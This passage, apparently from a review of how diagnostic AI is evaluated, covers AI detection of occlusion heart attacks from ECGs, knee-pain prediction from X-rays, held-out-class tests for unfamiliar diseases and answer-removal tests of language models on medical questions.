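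The criteria had not improved. Patients entered the Houston study only after a doctor or paramedic had raised the alarm, often because of the ST segment. If the hospital had sent another 200 patients with occlusions to an ordinary ward during those two years, every figure in the study would be the same. Cooper and colleagues say that their data cannot measure the sensitivity of routine care, because the data include only patients whom routine care had picked out.

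Such a group is suitable for studying false alarms, which was the researchers' main purpose. Of the 304 activations, 118 were false alarms, with no sudden occlusion to explain them, and the model correctly rejected 86 of these. Using the model to cancel activations would also have cancelled them for 20 of the 186 patients who did have an occlusion.

Emergency doctors at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York can raise an "OMI Alert" for other worrying ECG patterns as well as for ST elevation. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (Hellerman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of these alerts, including 363 ECGs that did not meet the STEMI criteria. In this group, the model flagged 49 of the 74 occlusions (66%) with high confidence and wrongly flagged 19 of the 289 ECGs without one. When the researchers also accepted its medium-confidence answers,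 it found 61 occlusions and raised 31 false alarms.

Across all the alerts, the high-confidence answers found 115 of 142 occlusions, or 81%. The article reports a sensitivity of 90.0% for this group, which is inconsistent with its own counts, and one passage gives the number of occlusions without ST elevation as 67 instead of 74. The study can reveal occlusions that the STEMI criteria miss, but it leaves out patients whose ECG did not concern anyone.

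A study by Federico Nani at Central Hospital Bolzano in Italy started with a wider group, 1,490 patients who had suspicious symptoms but no ST elevation on their first ECG. NDTV's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Shows Higher Accuracy In Identifying Occlusive Heart Attack* (2026) reports that AI software reading the ECGs flagged 108 of these patients, 17 of them wrongly, and missed 27 occlusions. It therefore found 91 of the 118 occlusions (77%), with a specificity of 99%.

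The study's comparison with doctors is harder to interpret. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) said in a press release that human reading of the ECG correctly identified occlusions in 42% of cases. That figure may be the share of patients given an angiogram who turned out to have an occlusion, since 118 of 283 is 42%. If so, the comparable figure for the software is the 84% of its alarms that were correct, not its 77% sensitivity.

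The study also relied on troponin to rule out an occlusion in the other 1,207 patients. If any of them had an occlusion, the study counted the usual pathway's mistake as correct and would have counted the software as wrong for disagreeing. Troponin that stays normal is good evidence against a heart attack, so there may have been few such patients. An angiogram for a random sample of the 1,207 would settle the question, but it would expose people to an invasive procedure they probably didn't need.

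### Where an occlusion begins and ends

Cardiologists who replace STEMI with OMI get a new boundary to argue about. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, a review of patients with occlusions but no ST elevation, notes that there is no standard definition. The studies differ mainly in how they treat arteries that still let some blood through:

| Source | Arteries that count as an occlusion |
|---|---|
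| Herman and colleagues | TIMI grade 0–1, or grade 2–3 with urgent reopening |
| Cooper and colleagues | Grade 0–2 with any positive troponin, or grade 3 with very high troponin |
| Kirsten and colleagues, main definition | Grade 0–1, or grade 2 with severe narrowing and high troponin |
| *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, proposal for research | Grade 0–2, and possibly grade 3 with other evidence of a recent occlusion |

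The choice of definition affects the model's measured performance. When Herman and colleagues counted only arteries with grade 0 or 1 as occluded, the model's sensitivity rose from 80.6% to 87.5%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 78% to 49%. So roughly 150 of the 394 occlusions it found under the main definition were in arteries that still had at least partial flow when doctors looked.

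It makes sense to include some of these arteries, because a clot can partly dissolve before the angiogram. Herman and colleagues cite evidence that this happens, with or without drugs, in up to a quarter of STEMI patients. But they choose which arteries to include by whether doctors reopened them urgently. Doctors are more likely to hurry if the ECG looks alarming, so the outcome partly depends on the test the study is evaluating. ST elevation could make a patient more likely to count as having OMI, which would make both the old criteria and the model look more accurate than they are.

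Angiography has other weaknesses as a reference. In the 2023 test set, doctors performed it in only 62% of visits, at a median of 13.4 hours. An artery that was blocked when the patient had the ECG could have reopened by then. Kirsten and colleagues also point out the opposite error, in which an artery that has been blocked for years looks like a new occlusion even though it did not cause the current attack. Adding a troponin threshold helps with both problems, but someone has to choose the threshold.

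These errors make the exact sensitivity uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the model and the STEMI criteria, because the researchers scored both against the same outcomes. The model also separated patients with and without occlusions about equally well under all five definitions that Herman and colleagues tried, with AUCs from 0.929 to 0.942.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Powerful Medical (2026), which sells the model as Queen of Hearts, names Robert Herman as its co-founder and chief medical officer, and several of his co-authors on the 2023 study list the company as an affiliation. The company also ran the model on the ECGs in the Houston study. As precautions, independent clinicians reviewed the angiograms for the European test set, and the company did not see the Houston patients' results when it ran the model.

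A result from a group without a stake in the product would be stronger evidence. Researchers at Uppsala University and the University of São Paulo developed a separate model that detects occlusions and predicts which artery is blocked. Estado de Minas' *IA detecta infarto grave e localiza artéria bloqueada com alta precisão* (2026) reports that they trained it on 540,372 ECGs from Swedish emergency patients, only 1,583 of them from patients with OMI, and validated it in Brazil. The model is still experimental, but its existence suggests that the signal in the ECG is not limited to one company's data.

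### Whether finding more occlusions helps patients

There is strong evidence that ECGs contain information about occlusions that the STEMI criteria discard, but much weaker evidence that patients benefit when doctors act on it. Older studies found that NSTEMI patients with an occlusion died at about twice the rate of those without one, even though they were younger and had fewer other illnesses. This shows that the group is at high risk, but not that emergency treatment would reduce the risk.

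Kirsten and colleagues found a smaller difference. Over five years, patients with an occlusion had 1.13 times the death rate of other NSTEMI patients after adjustment for age and other conditions (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.63). One possible reason is that doctors had recognised many of the patients with an occlusion as urgent from persistent pain, high troponin or other ECG changes. These patients had an angiogram after a median of 7.2 hours, compared with 19.6 hours for the others.

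Among the patients with an occlusion, those who had an earlier angiogram did not clearly live longer. But that analysis included only 41 deaths, too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients sooner, which can make early treatment look less effective than it is. A trial that assigns the approach at random, or nearly so, avoids this bias.

DIFOCCULT-3 is such a trial. It assigns interventional cardiologists, who perform angiograms, to one of two approaches, and each patient gets the approach of the team on duty. One group uses the STEMI and NSTEMI categories, while the other looks for occlusions using clinical judgement, AI readings of the ECG and ultrasound of the heart. *A Diagnostic Paradigm Shift in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, which describes the design, gives the main outcome as death or readmission to hospital for any reason within a year.

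The results presented in March 2026 concern diagnosis only. Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, analysed the 4,089 of the trial's 6,007 patients who had no diagnostic ST elevation. Guidelines already include criteria for high-risk NSTEMI, which are meant to catch occlusions that the ST segment does not reveal. Doctors using these criteria identified 98 of 1,287 occlusions (7.6%, although the abstract prints 7.1%), while doctors using the OMI approach identified 811 of 1,274 (63.7%).

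The better detection came with more false alarms, but it is unclear how many. Aslanger and Aggul report a specificity of 79.9% for the OMI approach, but they also report that doctors judged 1,115 of the 2,195 patients in that group to need urgent treatment. If 811 of these had an occlusion, the other 304 were false alarms. The group had 921 patients without an occlusion, so the specificity would be about 67%. The share of patients with an occlusion is also surprisingly high, at 58% in one group and 68% in the other. A full report may explain these figures.

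Even if this trial identified every occlusion correctly, that would not show that patients did better. An emergency angiogram carries risks, and each false alarm uses a team and a room that another patient may need. If the OMI approach reduces deaths or readmissions, emergency doctors will have a strong case for changing their categories. If it does not, "NSTEMI" may be detailed enough for deciding how quickly to treat, though still too coarse to describe what has happened to the artery.

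Regulators and hospitals are acting before this question is settled. Powerful Medical announced in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised its model to flag ECGs that suggest an urgent problem and notify clinicians. The company cites randomised trials among its supporting studies, but its announcement highlights better detection, fewer false positives and faster treatment. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* recommends that hospitals use OMI alongside the existing categories until trials show whether earlier recognition improves outcomes.

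### Knee pain that the X-ray grade does not explain

Besides a second doctor's view of the patient's body, such as an angiogram, an evaluator can use an outcome that the patient reports. Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on features such as bony spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. The grade can influence who gets a knee replacement. But many people with a low grade have severe pain, and in the United States Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade.

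One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress or worse access to treatment. Another is that something in the knee causes the pain and the grade leaves it out. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades cannot help decide between these explanations, because it learns to ignore whatever the radiologists ignore.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a neural network to predict, from X-rays, the pain that patients reported in each knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, they report that the radiographic grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction for 43%. They found similar results when they compared patients by income and education.

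Suppose Black patients' pain scores are on average 10 points worse than white patients'. If researchers compare only knees with the same radiographic grade, a gap of 9.1 points remains, so the grade accounts for 9% of the original gap. If they instead compare knees for which the network predicts the same pain, the remaining gap is 5.7 points, so the network's prediction accounts for 43%.

Pain is a poor measure of what is wrong with a knee. It varies with sleep, mood, other illnesses and painkillers, and a damaged hip can cause pain that the patient feels in the knee. These factors may explain much of the remaining 57%. But the network had no data on mood or medication, so whatever it used to predict pain had to leave some trace in the X-ray.

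That trace need not be a cause of pain. If the network could infer a patient's race, weight or clinic from the image, it could predict more pain for the groups that report more, and so account for part of the gap without detecting anything wrong in the knee. Pierson and colleagues found that the network's success depended on training it on a diverse set of patients. We would expect this if some painful features are more common in groups that earlier research neglected, but diversity might also help a network that had learned to recognise the groups themselves.

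Comparing the two knees of the same person is a good way to distinguish these explanations, because race, income, mood and medication are the same for both. If the knees have equal radiographic grades and the network predicts more pain in the one that hurts more, the X-ray must contain something relevant to that knee that the grade omits.

The 43% is best read as evidence that the grade is incomplete, and as a rough guide to how much it might leave out. It doesn't show that damage visible on the X-ray causes 43% of the gap. The network predicts a pain score but doesn't identify the missing category, so a surgeon would still need to know which structure is damaged and whether an operation would repair it.

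### The new outcome can leave things out too

An outcome used in place of a label is also a measurement, and it can have the same problem. The philosopher Eran Tal's *Target Specification Bias, Counterfactual Prediction, and Algorithmic Fairness in Healthcare* (2023) discusses target specification bias, which arises when the variable a model learns to predict does not match what decision-makers want to know. More data will not remove this bias, because the mismatch is in the definition of the outcome.

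Tal argues that the mismatch often arises because decision makers care about what would happen under a different course of action, whereas records contain only what did happen. An emergency doctor wants to know whether a patient's heart muscle will die unless someone opens the artery now, but the 2023 ECG study recorded whether an artery was blocked at the time of the angiogram or whether doctors had reopened it urgently. Similarly, a surgeon wants to know whether an operation would relieve a patient's pain, but the knee study recorded how much pain the patient had without surgery.

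An outcome can be objective and complete and still mislead in this way. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict death from the first ECG. Of every 100 patients with pattern P, 30 would die without emergency treatment, but doctors recognise the pattern and treat all of them, so only 5 die. Of every 100 patients with pattern Q, 10 die with or without emergency treatment. The model will correctly predict a higher death rate for Q than for P. If the hospital uses the model to decide who needs emergency treatment, it will put the wrong patients first.

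Testing the model on more of the hospital's records would confirm its predictions, since the same doctors treated those patients too. The hospital would instead need evidence of how similar patients fare under different treatments, ideally from a randomised trial. But withholding emergency treatment from patients with pattern P for a trial would be unethical, so the hospital might have to rely on older records or on differences between hospitals.

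Using several outcomes with different weaknesses also helps. The five definitions of OMI gave similar results in the 2023 study, which makes it unlikely that the model's success depends on one choice of threshold. But all five relied on the same angiograms, so they share the problem of arteries that reopened before the angiogram. Measuring infarct size, the amount of heart muscle that died, does not require catching the artery while it is blocked. Infarct size is one of DIFOCCULT-3's secondary outcomes, but it also reflects treatment. If doctors reopen an artery in time, there may be little damage to measure.

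## Withholding a known disease to see whether the system reports something unfamiliar

An evaluator who cannot measure an independent outcome can instead create a missing category on purpose. In a held-out-class test, she removes a listed disease from the training data and checks whether the retrained system flags its cases as unfamiliar. She knows the true diagnosis of every case, so she can count how often the system fails. The test has six steps:

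1. Pick one listed disease and remove all its cases from the training data. Deleting only the label is not enough, because the system would still learn from those cases under any other labels they carry.
2. Retrain the system on the remaining diseases.
3. Choose a score for how unfamiliar a case looks, and a threshold above which the system flags it. Use only the remaining diseases to set the threshold.
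4. Run the system on cases of the withheld disease and on new cases of the remaining diseases, all from patients outside the training data.
5. Report the detection rate (the share of withheld-disease cases it flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of familiar cases it flags). A system that flagged everyone would have a perfect detection rate, so neither figure means much alone.
6. Return the disease to the training data and repeat the test with another one.

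Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, ran this test on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They set the threshold so that the system would wrongly flag 5% of familiar recordings from a separate group of patients as unfamiliar. Accepting 10% could let the system detect more of the unfamiliar recordings, so researchers also report measures that don't depend on the choice of threshold.

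The most common measure is AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections), which here compares the unfamiliarity scores of withheld-disease cases with those of familiar cases. Another measure is the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the system flags, say, 95% of the withheld disease's cases, then calculates what share of familiar cases it also flags.

A classifier's AUROC and its false alarm rate can give quite different impressions of how well it detects unfamiliar diseases. Jansi and Kavitha (2026), in *PEOS-Net*, trained a classifier on eight classes of tomato leaf photographs and withheld two diseases. The AUROC was 0.87, but detecting 95% of the leaves with withheld diseases would have meant flagging 49% of the familiar leaves. Both figures make the classifier look better than it would be on a really unknown disease, because they tuned the score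 and threshold on other photographs of the same two diseases, and nobody has such photographs of an unknown one.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest method flags a case as unfamiliar if no listed disease gets a high probability. It often fails because softmax compares the listed diseases only with one another. The highest probability can also rise with the strength of the image's features. A classifier computes its scores as z = Wh, where h is the list of feature values, so doubling every feature doubles the gap between any two scores. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives the leading label a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. An unfamiliar disease that strongly activates the features of a listed one can therefore get a higher probability for that label than a real case of the listed disease does.

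*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a classifier for surgical instruments. When the classifier answered "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from a different operation.

The energy score, −log Σ exp(zᵢ), uses the total that softmax divides out. The two pairs of scores that earlier had the same softmax probabilities, (3.4, 0) and (−4.4, −7.8), have energies of −3.4 and 4.4. A higher energy should mean a less familiar image, but ordinary training doesn't control the total, so the total may not be low for an unfamiliar disease.

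Distance scores use the features instead of the final probabilities. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance:

D_k = √[(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)]

Here h is the case's features, μ_k is their average among training cases of disease k, and Σ describes how much the features vary within a disease and how they vary together. If a feature averages 10, a value of 15 is very unusual when the standard deviation is 1, because it is five standard deviations away, but unremarkable when the standard deviation is 5. The system flags a case that is far from every listed disease.

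As with clustering, this can work only if the features capture what is different about the case. Gutbrod and colleagues found that several methods had trouble recognising images with moderate surgical smoke, probably because training a network to identify instruments does little to make it represent smoke.

Evidence-based uncertainty changes the classifier itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, used it in a system called UIOS, which reads photographs of the retina. For each of K conditions, the network outputs an amount of evidence, e_k, that cannot be negative. The system then calculates

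S = Σ (e_k + 1),  p_k = (e_k + 1)/S,  u = K/S

where p_k is the probability of condition k and u is the uncertainty. UIOS has nine conditions. With no evidence for any of them, S is 9, each condition has a probability of 11%, and u is 1. With 27 units of evidence, all for glaucoma, S is 36, glaucoma has a probability of 78% and u is 0.25. With 171 units, the probability is 96% and u is 0.05. The threshold was 0.1158, so UIOS would flag the 78% answer and accept the 96% one.

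The advantage over softmax is that total evidence counts as well as the balance between conditions. But the network still learns what counts as evidence from the nine conditions, so an unfamiliar disease whose damage looks like glaucoma can produce a lot of evidence.

### Unfamiliar diseases and unfamiliar images

Wang and colleagues trained UIOS on 6,016 photographs in nine categories and collected separate photographs of conditions outside those categories. This was not a strict held-out-class test, which would have removed a condition from the training data and retrained the system. The table shows how often UIOS flagged each kind of image.

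| Images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained conditions, from the researchers' clinics | 2,010 | 9.75% |
| Trained conditions, from a public collection | 435 | 23.22% |
| Trained conditions with early or unclear signs | 3,716 | 47.55% |
| Untrained conditions, from the researchers' clinics | 1,380 | 86.67% |
| Untrained conditions, from the public collection | 502 | 82.27% |
| Retinal photographs too poor to use | 1,066 | 89.40% |
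| Retinal scans showing blood vessels | 304 | 99.01% |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans | over 6,000 | 99.81% |
| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 96.18% |

The images that were not retinal photographs were the easiest to flag, though UIOS still accepted about 650 of them and gave each a retinal diagnosis. An everyday photograph differs from a retina in colour, texture and shape, and almost any of these differences can affect the features the system computes. A retina with a disease left out of training has blood vessels and an optic nerve like those in the training images, and may differ only in a small patch that looks like damage from a disease the system was trained on. A high detection rate for everyday photographs is therefore poor evidence that a system can detect new diseases.

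The public collection offers the best comparison because its trained and untrained conditions came from the same source. UIOS flagged 82% of the untrained conditions and 23% of the trained ones, so it did respond to the disease as well as the source. The test may have been a little too easy, because Wang and colleagues left out 63 images from that collection to avoid confusion, including images of cotton-wool spots and bleeding in front of the retina. Both can occur in diabetic retinopathy, one of the nine trained conditions, so these images would probably have been harder to flag.

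UIOS also flagged nearly half of the images that showed early or unclear signs of a condition it was trained on. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold to separate right from wrong answers about the conditions used in training, so a flag doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar disease from an unclear case of a familiar one.

### Results since 2023

*Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to UIOS that reads cross-sectional retinal scans instead of photographs. The system was trained on 11 conditions. It flagged 84.7% of 6,656 scans from the researchers' own clinic showing diseases left out of its training, compared with 81.6% for UIOS. It flagged 9.9% of scans of conditions it was trained on. It also flagged 89.6% of scans of untrained diseases from other institutions, but this is weaker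 evidence that it recognizes unfamiliar diseases, because those scans came from different machines. In 40.4% of scans of trained conditions from other sources, the system gave the correct diagnosis but flagged it anyway.

In 2025, Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on tumour tissue, surgical video and brain scans, and found the same difficulty in separating a new disease from a new machine. They distinguished near cases, which resemble the training images, from far cases, such as a scan of a different organ. On the near cases, the highest class probability had an average AUROC of 0.53, little better than guessing. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted about 92% of the unfamiliar ones. The energy score did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.49.

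Distance-based methods did better, with the best averaging an AUROC of 0.96 and the next best 0.81. The best method measures distance at many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to edges and colours. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It separated tissue samples almost perfectly when they came from another species, scanner and hospital. It did much worse when only the type of cell differed, which is closer to the problem of finding a new disease.

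The method was trained on brain scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients. It perfectly separated the training images from other scans in the same two categories that came from a different scanner or used a different MRI setting. This would help engineers detect equipment changes, but a clinic looking for missing diseases would count every such flag as a false alarm. The method had also used examples of unfamiliar images to decide how much weight to give each layer.

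Labels such as "near" can hide these differences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses the term for withheld classes from the same dataset, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues also use it for CT scans given to a network trained on MRI. Readers need to check how the unfamiliar images differed from the training images before comparing two scores.

The seizure study by Bakhtiarvand and colleagues gives the most discouraging recent result. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled recordings and fine-tuned it on four seizure types. They then withheld each type in turn, fine-tuned again on the other three, and repeated the process with three random divisions of the patients. All seven scores they tried had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58 for the withheld types. Four rarer types, which had too few patients for training, were somewhat easier to detect,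 with a best AUROC of 0.66.

Detection therefore ranges from fairly good for retinal diseases left out of training to barely better than guessing for seizure types. A hospital can't assume a method that works in one specialty will work in another.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detection rate can produce mostly wrong flags if unlisted diseases are rare. Consider a hypothetical clinic in which 1% of patients have an unlisted disease, and a system that detects 87% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 patients:

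- 100 have an unlisted disease, and the system flags 87 of them
- 9,900 have a listed disease, and the system flags 495 of them

That makes 582 flags, of which 87, or 15%, are right. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of unlisted cases, the share of flags that are right is

dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

For half the flags to be correct, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% in the clinic. At the rates UIOS achieved on the public collection, it would raise 82 correct flags and about 2,300 wrong ones, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. This problem would not show up in the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common unlisted diseases are.

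The system could still be useful. If a specialist spends five minutes on each of the 582 flags, the clinic finds one patient with an unlisted disease for every 33 minutes of her time. Some of the other flags also help, because about 17% of the familiar photographs that UIOS flagged in its main test had a wrong diagnosis. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that evaluations of systems for detecting rare events report what share of alerts are correct and how much work it takes to check them. A clinic can use those figures to decide whether it has enough staff to check the alerts.

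### From a withheld disease to an unknown one

The 87% in this example depends on the assumption that a system will detect missing diseases as often as the diseases it was tested on. That assumption is doubtful. Diseases often get onto a list because doctors can tell them apart with the tests they have, and a disease may be missing because it looks like something else. If so, missing diseases will be harder to flag than withheld ones, and the withholding test will overestimate how well the system works.

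The seizure results show that the error can also go the other way, since the rare types were easier to detect than the withheld ones. One likely reason is that the four common labels overlap. Annotators use "focal non-specific" for seizures that start in one part of the brain but lack clear evidence of a more specific type, such as "complex partial", which is another of the four labels. Withholding either one leaves a very similar label in training. The rare types also came from only 17 patients, so peculiarities of those patients may have made their recordings easier to flag.

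A test on withheld diseases is more convincing if there is some reason to expect the unknown disease to resemble them. Chharia and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model on healthy people and patients with bacterial pneumonia, then tested it on COVID-19, SARS and MERS. They explicitly assume that a future pandemic might come from a similar coronavirus that affects the lungs and shows up on X-rays. Success with three coronaviruses is some evidence about a fourth, but little about a disease that produces a different pattern or leaves the lungs clear.

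Results also depend on which class the evaluator withholds. *MRCER-DR*, a 2026 study of attacks on computer networks, tried three sets of withheld attacks on one dataset, and the detection rate ranged from 76.4% to 83.1%. In *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor*, also from 2026, the best methods had an AUROC above 0.95 with lying down withheld, but every method did worse with running withheld. An evaluator who withheld only lying down would have overestimated how well the methods detect unfamiliar activities.

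An evaluator should therefore withhold each disease in turn and publish every result, because an average can hide a disease that the system almost never flags as unfamiliar. This requires retraining the system once per disease, and more often if she wants to know how much the results vary by chance. For a long list, she could withhold a sample of diseases, including some that closely resemble others on the list. She should also report how many patients each result is based on. The rarest of the four common seizure types had only three test patients in each division of the data.

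She should then add an external set of cases from another hospital or collection, with both listed and unlisted diseases, so that she can tell whether the system is responding to the disease or to the new source. *CLASP* (2026) tests several kinds of unfamiliarity separately. Its familiar chest X-rays show pneumonia or no disease, and it compares them with X-rays showing other findings, X-rays of children, and everyday photographs. If a system flagged the children's X-rays as often as the new findings, its flags would be poor evidence of an unlisted disease.

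Building an external set takes time because experts have to confirm the diagnoses. For the six findings withheld from training in the CXR-LT competition, the organisers started with 159 candidate X-rays from an outside collection. They kept an image only if at least two radiologists confirmed the finding, which left 79 (*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*).

Neither rotation nor an external set tests for unlisted diseases that are already in the training data under another name. For example, the health centre's records list lung cancer as asthma, so a new patient with lung cancer will look familiar to a network trained on them. Her features may be close to the asthma average, and the network's evidence for asthma may be high. A standard held-out-class test misses this problem because it removes every case of the withheld disease. The evaluator could instead relabel those cases as a similar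 listed disease and retrain the system. If the system then stops flagging the disease, the detection rate from the standard test applies only to diseases that are absent from the training data. To find unlisted diseases that are present in the data, the evaluator would need to look for hidden subclasses or test the categories against an independent outcome.

Pretraining makes it harder to withhold a disease. The network in the seizure study had already processed unlabelled recordings from 30 of the 206 patients, although only one of those 30 had a rare seizure type. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a 2026 meta-analysis, recommends testing language models on diseases held out from their development. But if a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably covers most named diseases, and an evaluator cannot easily remove one from the data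 and retrain the model.

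## Removing the right answer from a language model's options

An evaluator can rarely remove a disease from a language model's training data, but she can remove it from the answers that the model may choose. An answer-removal test has four steps:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions that each have one correct option, and measure the model's accuracy on them.
2. In every question, replace the correct option with "None of the other answers".
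3. Ask a clinician to confirm that this is now the right answer, and drop any question where she could defend another option.
4. Put the altered questions to the model and compare its accuracy on the two versions.

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) reproduce a typical question, which describes a 47-year-old man with sudden severe chest pain, a heart murmur and weak pulses in both legs. The right answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. If an evaluator replaces that option, the model should reject the other nine, which include a heart attack and a thoracic aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the same artery. Aneurysms can tear, so a clinician might decide "aneurysm" is still a defensible answer and drop the question.

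The test measures whether a model will reject a list of answers that leaves out the right one. A model that always picks from the list will never report that a category is missing. But a model that passes the test may still fail to notice a missing category in a clinic, where the task is harder. The test includes the option "None of the other answers", which indicates that the list may be incomplete. The missing disease is also usually in the model's training data, so the model can work out the diagnosis and see that it isn't listed. It could not do this with a disease that medicine hasn't described yet.

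### Early results on medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the test on MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the right answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this option was correct in 68 of them. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both versions of the 68 questions. Three of the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but the article's text and table differ on which of these had which result. The figures below are from the table.

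| Model | Original questions right, of 68 | Altered questions right, of 68 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Unclear which | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Unclear which | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| Unclear which | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest drops, are the two that their developers trained to reason at length before answering. With only 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain. The published 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. (The limits of all six intervals are multiples of 1/74, so the researchers may have calculated them on a slightly different set of questions.)

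The altered questions are harder than the originals, so even a careful reasoner could do worse on them. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would do equally well on both versions, and that the drops suggest it was matching familiar patterns. This goes too far. To answer the original question about chest pain, a model only has to rank a dissection above the alternatives, but to answer the altered one, it has to determine that each remaining diagnosis fits too poorly to be right.

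No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how far, if at all, their scores would have dropped. They might well have, since the Stanford doctors who estimated the probabilities of diagnoses for a woman with abdominal pain assigned too little probability to "none of the above" when the list was short.

In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with 2,382 clinical questions and 23 model configurations. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23, for example from 82% to 66% for Gemma 4 31B and from 79% to 68% for Qwen3.8 27B. Jev, a service that scores whatever options its user supplies, dropped from 78% to 66%.

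A model might fail to reject a list because it never knew the right answer. To rule this out, Du and colleagues also looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly before the right answer was removed. Gemma 4 31B rejected the altered list in 70% of these and Qwen3.8 27B in 73%. In the rest, they picked a wrong diagnosis, even though they had picked the right one when it was listed. Some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, but both models were right around 80% of the time, so there can't have been many. Both models would probably do better if they were allowed to reason first, as they normally would be in a hospital.

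### The humility deficit

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, varying both the number of wrong options and the wording of the option to abstain. They call the difference between two rates the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is listed − abstention rate when it is missing

A model that finds the right answer 80% of the time when it is among the options, but abstains only 50% of the time when that answer is missing, has a deficit of 30 percentage points.

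Two of the question sets came from medical exams. The third came from the Clinical Challenges in the *JAMA* journals, which describe a real patient with a complicated case and ask what the doctor should do next. When the options were three wrong answers and "None of the Above", GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" on about 30% of the altered *JAMA* questions and GPT-5.2 on about 50%. Several smaller models chose it less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

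The deficit tended to be larger in bigger models, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a failure of scaling. But a model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both parts, so its deficit is zero. Very small models had low deficits partly because they did badly on both parts. A hospital that chose a model by its deficit alone might therefore get one that knew almost no medicine.

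Abstention also fell faster than accuracy as the number of wrong options grew, about three to four times as fast in GPT-5.2. Some of this decline is expected because a model has to dismiss every option before it can reject the list. If it correctly dismisses any single wrong option 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject a list of two wrong options 64% of the time and a list of three 51% of the time. An equally fallible doctor would show the same decline. By this reasoning, models should be especially unlikely to reject a long list of wrong options, such as a hospital's diagnosis codes.

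The wording of the option made a large difference. With the same *JAMA* questions and the same three wrong options, GPT-5.2 abstained this often:

| Option offered | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | about 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

The three options aren't quite equivalent, although Guo and colleagues treat them that way because each lets the model avoid a wrong answer. If a model has worked out what to do next but that step isn't listed, "I don't know" would be false. This may explain part of the drop from 50% to 25%. But in those cases the model chose a wrong option instead of abstaining in another way, and a wrong answer is surely worse than an awkwardly worded refusal.

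The researchers then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, telling the models to choose the first if they could rule out every listed answer and the second if they were too unsure. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. On the *JAMA* questions, the 17 models chose it 5% of the time on average, while 71% of answers were wrong. A doctor therefore has no reason to be reassured when a model never says it is unsure.

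*CLEAR* says in its summary that merely adding "I don't know" as an option increases the number of wrong answers, but its detailed results are mixed. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* questions and fell by 2 on MedQA. When the model reasoned step by step, wrong answers fell by 6 points on the *JAMA* questions and rose by 7 on MedQA. With 400 questions in each set, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

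"None of the Above" may also not always have been the right answer. Guo and colleagues altered thousands of questions automatically and don't describe any check by a clinician, whereas Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of 100 questions after a clinician's check. Questions about what to do next are particularly open to dispute, because several actions may be reasonable. If a third of the altered *JAMA* questions still had a defensible answer, a faultless model would abstain on only two-thirds of them, and GPT-5.2's 50% would look much better. But faulty questions cannot explain the difference between the three wordings, because all three were tested on the same questions.

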